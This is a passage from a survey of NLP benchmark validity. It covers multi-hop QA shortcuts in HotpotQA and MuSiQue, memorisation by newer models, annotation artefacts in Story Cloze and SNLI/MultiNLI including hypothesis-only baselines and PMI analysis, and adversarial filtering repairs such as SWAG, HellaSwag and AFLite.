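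One HotpotQA question is about the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve that protects the habitat of a certain animal. It asks what people used to call that animal. The intended route has two steps:

1. One paragraph explains that the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. Another explains that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

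The distractors are about a nature reserve in northern France, a village in Provence known for its fossils, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park and a geological reserve in Guadeloupe, and three reserves or islets in and around Saint Barthélemy. None is about an animal species, so a reader looking for an animal's former name can go straight to the bonobo paragraph without finding out which animal lives at Lomako. This happened because the search program looked for text resembling the question, which contains the words "Réserve Naturelle", and so it returned nature reserves. One distractor about another ape with an old name would have forced the reader to find out which ape lives at Lomako.

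Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how common this is. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This system could not combine information from two paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the "what" or "who", it still scored 52.1.

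They also withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs from graduate students. On 200 questions of the bonobo type, where an unnamed person or thing links the paragraphs, the students' F1 was 82.1, while others who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Some students may have supplied the missing fact from memory, so this comparison alone does not prove that the questions had one step. A manual audit of 100 such questions is more informative:

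| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both steps | 27% |
| One step is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One step is enough because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| The question has only one step | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

The bonobo question belongs in the second row. For the third row, Min and colleagues give a question about the industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so a reader can ignore the clue about shipbuilding. Better distractors could fix the questions in the second row but not those in the next two rows, which together make up a third of the sample.

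HotpotQA also contains questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. These were a better test, because the one-paragraph system never had both facts to compare and performed close to chance on most of them.

Min and colleagues tried to replace the weak distractors with stronger ones. From 50 candidate paragraphs for each question, they chose the eight most likely to mislead their own system, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training the system on distractors chosen in the same way raised its F1 to 60.1. As with the altered SQuAD passages, training removed most of the added difficulty.

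Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, independently reached a similar conclusion. Their system scored each sentence on its own and picked one that contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question is about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is supposed to get from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence with the answer contains "hotel company" and "head office", so matching those words is enough to find it. The 57.2% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

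Their other benchmark, WikiHop, offers a list of possible answers. A system that saw only the question and the list chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Published systems that also read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine wrong options drawn at random from the documents. A system without the documents got 68.0%, and another system with the documents got only 70.0% on the same questions. They advised researchers to make systems extract answers from the text, because a list of options reveals too much about the answer.

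### How much of a score comes from combining facts

These experiments prove that a system could do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs, but not that the leading systems, which could combine them, failed to do so. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much any given system relies on what they called "disconnected reasoning" (DiRe), which means handling each supporting fact separately and never using one to find or interpret another.

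Their example is a question about the country that became independent in the year the Cold War began. A system should find the year, 1947, and use it to pick out India. But if the passages mention only one country gaining independence, it can answer "India" without knowing anything about the Cold War. The probe for a question with two supporting facts works like this:

1. Remove the first fact, run the system, and record its answer and its confidence.
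2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

The system never sees both facts together, so if the answer it keeps is right, it did not find that answer by connecting them. Trivedi and colleagues subtracted the score a system could earn this way from its ordinary score. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. A much simpler baseline from 2018 had about as many points left. On a stricter measure, which also required systems to identify the right paragraphs, XLNet led the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts. By this estimate, most of the apparent progress in multi-step reasoning came from getting better at answering questions without combining facts.

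The estimate is probably too harsh, because a system that can answer without a fact may still use the fact when it is there. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe penalises a system that already knows the missing fact and connects it correctly with the other. This problem is much more serious for current models than for one like XLNet, where it mattered little.

### Building questions from single steps

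The same team then built a benchmark on which disconnected reasoning would fail, described by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*. A little algebra explains their aim. Suppose that a system performs each step correctly with probability p, so that it completes all k steps with probability p^k. Suppose also that it can skip to the last step and get that right with probability r. Taking the steps in order pays only if

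r < p^k

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, completing every step works 81% of the time on two-step questions but only 66% of the time on four-step ones. A shortcut with a success rate of r = 0.7 is less accurate than this on two-step questions but more accurate on four-step ones. Adding steps can therefore favor the shortcut, so the benchmark's creators have to reduce r directly.

HotpotQA's workers had written whole questions. The MuSiQue team instead started with single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and joined pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" leads to Hifikepunye Pohamba. Joined together, they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The team used language models to filter the pairs before paid workers wrote out the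 final questions:

- They dropped a pair if a model could answer the opening question without its passage.
- They hid the linking name in the follow-up question and dropped the pair if a model could still find the answer. Just 26.5% of the follow-up questions survived.
- They divided the questions so that no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appeared again in the test set.
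- They took the distractors from paragraphs that supported other questions in their collection, and used up to 18 of them instead of eight.

MuSiQue contains 24,814 questions that take two to four steps to answer. A system that read only one paragraph scored an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. A system given only the question scored 19.6 on HotpotQA and 4.6 on MuSiQue.

Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset without some of these precautions. When they skipped the filtering of pairs, the one-paragraph system's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. When they divided the questions between training and test sets at random, as most benchmark creators do, it rose to 85.1, and a system that saw the paragraphs but no question reached 69.5. Single-step questions recur in many combinations, so a random division puts some of them in both sets and lets a system memorise their answers. This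 problem affects only questions built from reusable parts, and it was more damaging than the weak links that the filter removed.

MuSiQue was a real improvement, but 32.0 is still a considerable score for a system that can't combine paragraphs. The filters also removed only what the language models of 2021 could answer from incomplete input. Later models know far more, so they may be able to answer some of the remaining questions the same way.

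### Current models with evidence removed

The older critiques assumed that the system being tested was fine-tuned and answered by matching words. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) argues that word matching is the wrong thing to suspect in large language models, and proposes a test that adds complete but false chains of reasoning to the passages. A prompted model may also answer without using the passages, by remembering the answer from its training text.

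Memory now accounts for a large part of HotpotQA scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave three models the questions with no documents. GPT-5 answered 50.0% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31.1%. The team then replaced the people and places in the questions and documents with others that the models were unlikely to know. The scores without documents fell to 1.4%, 13.5% and 4.1%, partly because the team discarded any new item that a model could still answer without them.

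Some models can answer far more questions from memory than others. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four small open models, which answered only 2.8% to 9.3% of HotpotQA questions without the passages. *Hi-Q* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the questions alone, and it had an F1 of 39.7 on HotpotQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. The question-only system of 2021 had scored 19.6 and 4.6, even though it had trained on each benchmark and GPT-4o-mini had not. A low partial-input score therefore goes out of date, because the same questions become easier to answer from memory as models learn more.

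In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of multi-step benchmarks. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max the full set of documents, then removed the evidence for one step at a time. As a control, they removed the same amount of unrelated text. Their "behavioral necessity rate" is the share of a question's steps for which removing the evidence makes the model's answer wrong, averaged over the questions the model answers correctly with all the documents. If every step were necessary, the rate would be 100%.

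| Benchmark | Necessity rate | All evidence | Unrelated text removed | One step's evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA with false chains added | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

MuSiQue does better than HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set whose creators combined facts by fixed rules. But even on MuSiQue, nearly three-quarters of the correct answers stayed correct when a supposedly essential step was removed. The false chains, which follow the 2024 proposal, raised the rate further, though the HotpotQA questions in that row are a different sample.

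These low rates show that a correct answer on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the model found and connected the facts in the documents. They do not show that the models fail to reason in steps. A model that remembers who the first president of Namibia was, and then reads in the documents who succeeded him, has still taken both steps.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close both routes. They replaced the names with invented ones, so that memory would not help, and gave every step a complete rival path. In their example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are now in different museums. A model asked about the son can't just look for a museum, as a reader of the bonobo question could look for an animal. The average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions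 correctly with all the evidence present. About two-thirds of their wrong answers came from the end of a rival path.

The gap between the best and worst of the three models also grew, from 2.6 points on the original questions to 15.0 on the rebuilt ones. The original questions had probably hidden some of this difference because all three models could draw on what they remembered from Wikipedia. But harder questions can also spread scores out, so removing the shortcuts may not explain all of the change.

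Some benchmark creators now run the question-only test before they publish. *RECON* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use stored information, gave all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the accompanying files and removed the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. The older datasets remain in use. *GRASP* (2026) says HotpotQA is increasingly seen as nearly solved, and attributes this to both the dataset's shortcuts and models' memory of Wikipedia. But *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (October 2026) still treats HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as the standard multi-step benchmarks. Its baselines include GPT-4o-mini without any documents, so readers can see how much the retrieved text adds.

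## 2017 to 2018: annotation artefacts in crowd-written test items

A question-only test can reveal that a benchmark's questions contain clues to their answers, but not how the clues got there. In 2017 and 2018, several teams traced such clues to the writing tasks that benchmark creators set their paid workers. People who have to write a wrong answer, or a sentence that contradicts another, rely on a few habits that a simple classifier can learn to recognise. The resulting annotation artefacts make an item's answer predictable from only part of the item, without making the item itself incorrect.

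### Choosing an ending without reading the story

The Story Cloze Test asks a system to choose between two endings to a four-sentence story. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate". Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues introduced the test in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) because systems were doing well on an older test by using shallow tricks, such as always guessing the most common event.

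Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same worker write both endings to a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Each ending had to include a character from the story and make sense on its own. Three other workers then rated every completed story, and the team kept only the 3,742 of the 13,500 items on which all the ratings came out as intended. Nine baseline systems scored between 47.8% and 58.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The team thought it safe to say that any system that did well was showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

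Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then reached 72.4% with a classifier that worked without the stories. It used only the length of an ending, short sequences of words or parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. The best published system scored only 2.3 points higher. Cai, Tu and Gimpel independently got 72.5% from the endings alone.

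The differences between the endings were small. Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and". Wrong endings more often began with a name and contained more negative words such as "hates". They were also slightly shorter, averaging 8.47 words compared with 8.75 for right endings. When the classifier judged each ending separately, it was right 64.5% of the time. It did better on the actual test because it could compare two endings and choose the one more likely to be right.

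The nine baselines had not used these clues because the official training set contained only coherent stories, with no wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on the validation items, which include both right and wrong endings. A baseline's low score is therefore weak evidence that a test has no clues, unless the baseline could have learned them from its training data.

Schwartz and colleagues hypothesise that writing a wrong ending is like lying, since earlier studies had found that deceptive text also has fewer pronouns and more negative words. A simpler explanation is that negating the expected ending is the quickest way to write a wrong one. Either way, clearer instructions may reduce these patterns. Writers for COPA, another commonsense test, had been told to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the ending classifier scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA has just 1,000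 items, so the classifier also had less data to learn from.

*Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt by the creators of Story Cloze to fix their test. They collected new stories and had workers edit the real ending until the story no longer made sense. Workers could not simply insert "not" or change the length by more than three words. The accuracy of a classifier that saw only the endings fell from 71.5% on the old test to 64.4% on the new one. The leading system, which did read the stories, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the endings-only classifier. Sharma and colleagues inferred that the leading system had been relying on the biased endings. They acknowledged that 64.4% is still high for a classifier that ignores the story.

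### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The same problem appeared in natural language inference, a much more widely used kind of test. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers valued the task because it seems to require most of what understanding a sentence involves.

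*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which was built from captions of photographs on Flickr. About 2,500 workers saw a caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it, one for each label. This produced 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable dataset. Workers could also assume that both captions in a pair described the same scene. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" might not contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", because the sentences could be about different boats.

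For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the writer's label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, so most of the labels were sound.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government reports. The training set and the "matched" test items use only five of these, and the "mismatched" test items use the other five.

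### Labels without premises

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. FastText treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. If the hypotheses held no clues, it could do no better than always giving the most common label (the majority class).

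| Test set | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The small drop from matched to mismatched items suggests that the clues have more to do with the writing task than with the subject matter. Gururangan and colleagues identified several of the workers' habits. Given a premise about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote these three hypotheses:

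- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Workers made a sentence safely true by making it vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with "some" or "at least".
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." Workers added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" that the premise neither confirms nor excludes.
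- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers used negations such as "nobody" and "never", or an activity that conflicts with almost anything, such as sleeping. "Cat" was also a clue, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Hypothesis length was another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral lengthens it, and some workers wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

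Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. Bowman and colleagues had shown every worker the same example, based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

| What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Similar pattern in SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| A definitely true caption | "There are animals outdoors." | "Animal" and "outdoors" signal entailment |
| A caption that might be true | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | Purpose clauses signal neutral |
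| A definitely false caption | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | "Couch" signals contradiction |

Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. The match is suggestive, but nobody gave a comparison group a different example. Workers might also have used these strategies without the example, because they are obvious to anyone who has to write three sentences quickly.

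### Pointwise mutual information

To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together. The bottom is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. PMI is zero if these frequencies are equal, positive if the word occurs with the label more often than expected, and negative if it does so less often.

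Take an invented dataset with 30,000 words of hypotheses under each label:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest PMI | Highest PMI after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 20 | 40 | 540 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| outdoors | 800 | 300 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| man | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| All words, including others | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | | |

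For "nobody" and contradiction, p(word, label) is 540/90,000, or 0.006. The word makes up 600/90,000 of the text and the label covers a third of it, so the expected share is 0.0022. The ratio is 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.99. For "nobody" and entailment, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.30.

"Zebra" has the highest PMI in the table, although its three occurrences could easily be due to chance. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. "Zebra" then has counts of 100, 100 and 103, and its PMI falls almost to zero, while "nobody" stays near the top.

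A word can have a high PMI and still appear in few items. None of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The 67% must therefore come from many clues that each cover a few items, which makes them hard to remove with a list of banned words.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to divide the test sets. They called an item "easy" if the classifier had labelled it correctly without the premise, and "hard" if it had not. Three leading neural networks, trained in the normal way on both sentences, did far better on the easy items:

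| System | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI matched: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress and that the systems owed most of their success to the easy items. The second conclusion is true, but easy items make up 67% of SNLI and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, so they are only slightly over-represented. A system that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would, by definition, score 100% on the easy items and zero on the hard ones. DIIN scored 72.7% on the hard items, so it was getting a good deal of information from the premise.

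The hard score probably also underestimates how well DIIN would do on a test without clues. Some items are hard because their wording points to the wrong label, which is worse than having no clue. Others may be hard because the label is debatable. In 6.8% of the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, the other workers outvoted the writer. A sentence written as a contradiction will tend to be worded like one, so if the majority called it neutral, the classifier probably got it wrong and the item went into the hard set.

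The easy set is also impure, since it includes items without clues that the classifier guessed correctly. If the classifier correctly labelled every item with a clue and guessed among three labels on the rest, it would need clues in about half the items to score 67%, and about a quarter of the easy items would be lucky guesses.

The split therefore supports the conclusion that 86.5% overstated DIIN's skill at inference and 72.7% probably understated it. It does not show how much the systems actually used the clues, a question researchers later disputed.

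Gururangan and colleagues warn against trying to make a clean dataset by simply deleting the easy items. In the invented table, removing all 540 contradictions that contain "nobody" leaves 20 entailments and 40 neutral sentences. A system could then learn that "nobody" rules out contradiction, so the deletion replaces one artefact with another. Easy items also contain real inferences that a system ought to learn, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

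*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies that idea by having a language model write counterexamples. Every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction in the original data, while in the balanced set half are contradictions and half are entailments. But the new items had only those two labels, so neutral items fell to a sixth of the combined data, and a system could now score about 42% by giving every item the same non-neutral label.

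### Ten datasets, six with clues

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. Workers had written the hypotheses in two of the datasets and had only judged ready-made pairs in five. A program had converted the other three from datasets built for other tasks.

| Dataset | How its creators made it | Pairs, rounded | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
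|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Workers wrote | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Program converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Program converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Workers judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Workers judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Workers judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
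| MPE | Workers judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Workers judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Program converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Given only the hypothesis, the network beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets, by the widest margin on SNLI. On the other four, it gave the most common label every time. Those four are also the smallest datasets, so it may have had too few examples to learn any clues they contained. The result is therefore good evidence against the first six datasets but only weak evidence in favour of the other four.

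The clues varied by dataset. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found that some words predicted the label, such as "sleeping", which appeared in hypotheses labelled as contradictions 88% of the time. In FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, sometimes producing ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The network seems to have learned to associate bad grammar with "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

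SPR is a more debatable case. Its hypotheses attribute properties to the people and things in a sentence, and the network could correctly classify "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false without the premise. It beat the best published system, which used both sentences, by 6 points. But a person would also use this kind of world knowledge. Poliak and colleagues accept that it may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though they consider an item more interesting if it requires the premise. A hypothesis-only score does not show whether a model relied on world knowledge or on crowd workers' writing habits, such as their tendency to write about sleep.

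One possible response to the larger margins on SNLI and MultiNLI is to have workers only judge hypotheses, not write them. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tested two procedures in which a program proposed the pairs and workers labelled them. For the same amount of workers' time, models trained on the resulting data did no better on other datasets and tasks than models trained on pairs with worker-written hypotheses. Reducing the clues would help little if the items were less useful in other ways.

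*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites the 2018 results as a reason to check whether a multiple-choice score depends on the whole question.

### Items written by language models

Many benchmark creators now have language models write their items, which is cheaper and faster than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers, including the example about the dogs, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone.

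On the human-written hypotheses, a simple word-counting classifier scored 64% and a fine-tuned BERT scored 72%. On the model-written ones, the same two methods scored 80% to 92% and 86% to 96%. The full results for BERT also show how well the clues carry over from one writer to another:

| Classifier trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people's | Llama-2's | Mistral's | GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
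| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

A classifier trained only on sentences people wrote did better on GPT-4's sentences than on people's own. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same strategies, but more consistently. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer account of the same experiment, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report that a classifier limited to ten words still scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, but barely beat the majority class on SNLI. One model given one prompt uses fewer patterns than thousands of workers do, and repeats them.

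Several of the words that predicted the label came from the example in the prompt. "There" signalled entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses, "catch" signalled neutral in Llama-2's, and "sitting" and "couch" signalled contradiction in Mistral's. This makes it more plausible that the example also influenced the human workers, though models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, yet GPT-4's labels were the easiest to predict without the premise. The models tested were from 2023, and their output was unfiltered and came from a single prompt, so a newer model with varied prompts might do considerably better.

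Creators of newer datasets run hypothesis-only checks, but these can be too weak to detect artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of inference about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had an F1 of 77 to 87 with both sentences and 21 to 28 with only the hypothesis. Because random guessing would give about 33, the paper concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts. But if F1 is averaged over the three labels, a model that always answers "neutral" because the premise is missing would get about 17, however many clues the hypotheses contain. As with the Story Cloze baselines, a low score is little evidence that artefacts are absent unless the model was first trained on labelled hypotheses and could have learned the clues.

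## 2018 to 2025: attempted repairs and the dispute over partial-input baselines

By 2018, benchmark creators knew that people who write wrong answers for test items leave clues in them. They tried to repair their tests by discarding items that were easy for a model, by having people write items that a live model got wrong, and by editing items into pairs with different answers. The repairs lowered scores, sometimes by 30 points or more. But a lower score indicates a better test only if models had earned the lost points through shortcuts, and researchers disagreed about how much partial-input baselines, the usual evidence for shortcuts, could show about that.

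### Replacing the easy wrong endings

*SWAG* (2018) introduced a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. Each question gives a video caption and four possible continuations, one of which is the real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a procedure called adversarial filtering chose among them:

1. The language model writes many wrong endings for each caption.
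2. A program divides the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Classifiers learn from the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, the program replaces the generated endings that the classifiers easily recognise with others from the pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with a new random division each time, until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.
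6. People remove any generated ending that seems realistic.

People scored 88% on SWAG, and the best system at its release scored 59%. Within months BERT reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they removed the captions, leaving only the endings. When they kept the captions but scrambled the words of every ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. With both changes it scored 60.4%, slightly above the earlier system's 59% on intact questions.

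The weak point was the language model that wrote the endings. Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, and its accuracy on endings from SWAG's generator levelled off at about 75%. Presumably the pool held too few endings that BERT could mistake for real ones, so replacing endings did little to lower its accuracy. With endings written by OpenAI's original GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

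They then built HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions, using GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It uses how-to articles from WikiHow as well as video captions. One wrong ending is advice to stop at a red light for "no more than two seconds". People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

Before the human check in step 6, people answered only 60% of the video questions correctly. The filter keeps any ending that the classifier labels as the real one, and some of those endings are good continuations. Several rounds of checking raised human accuracy on these questions to 94%.

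Zellers and colleagues used the scores of existing models and the computing power behind them to estimate that reaching human level on HellaSwag would take over 100,000 years on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. By 2021, a model had scored 93%. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists six benchmarks built with the same kind of filtering as HellaSwag, and models had essentially solved each of them within a year or two. Those scores alone cannot show whether the newer models had more common sense or had found subtler clues.

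### Removing whole items

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement endings, so it cannot repair a dataset that already exists. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper method, AFLite, which deletes items instead:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the items, discard the sample, and use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Divide the items at random, train a simple classifier on one part, and record its predictions for the other. Do this many times.
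3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions for it that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided they exceed a threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If the classifiers predict an item's label 20 times and are right 18 times, the item's score is 0.9, which makes it a candidate for deletion if the threshold is 0.75.

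*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, the inference benchmark whose labels a classifier could often predict from the hypothesis alone. Filtering with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000.

| | All of SNLI | Random subset of 92,000 | Filtered set of 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
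| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that the smaller training set explains little of the fall. AFLite evidently removed many clues, since the hypothesis-only score dropped by 23.5 points to 48.5%, but that score is still well above the one-third expected from guessing.

AFLite also removed items that tested inference properly. Seeing the premise raised RoBERTa's score by 20.6 points on the full dataset but by only 14.1 on the filtered one. This is unsurprising, because AFLite bases its predictions on both sentences and deletes the items that are easy to predict, whether through a clue or through ordinary skill. Human scores also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues calculated them from the labels that SNLI's own workers had given, so the fall means that a larger share of the surviving items were ones on which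 the workers disagreed.

The evidence for AFLite is stronger when it is used to choose training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered set of 182,000 items and tested it on HANS, a separate benchmark with premises that share their words with the hypothesis but do not imply it. The model scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on three kinds of such items, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. The two versions scored within a few points of each other on most other outside tests.

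### Writing items against a live model

Some benchmark creators replaced the filter with people. Dynabench, a web platform described in 2021, let people write items while a model answered them. A writer succeeded if the model was wrong and other people agreed with the writer's answer. The creators could then train a stronger model on the collected items and start another round against it. Unlike a rule that only deletes items, people can invent new ones that target a weakness no existing item covers. But the items they write depend on the model they are trying to beat.

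In 2021, Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, and George Dahl objected to both kinds of adversarial collection. They argued that these methods guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities a benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, if the model that filters the items or that writers try to beat already handles negation well, few items about negation will end up in the benchmark, even though negation is part of understanding language.

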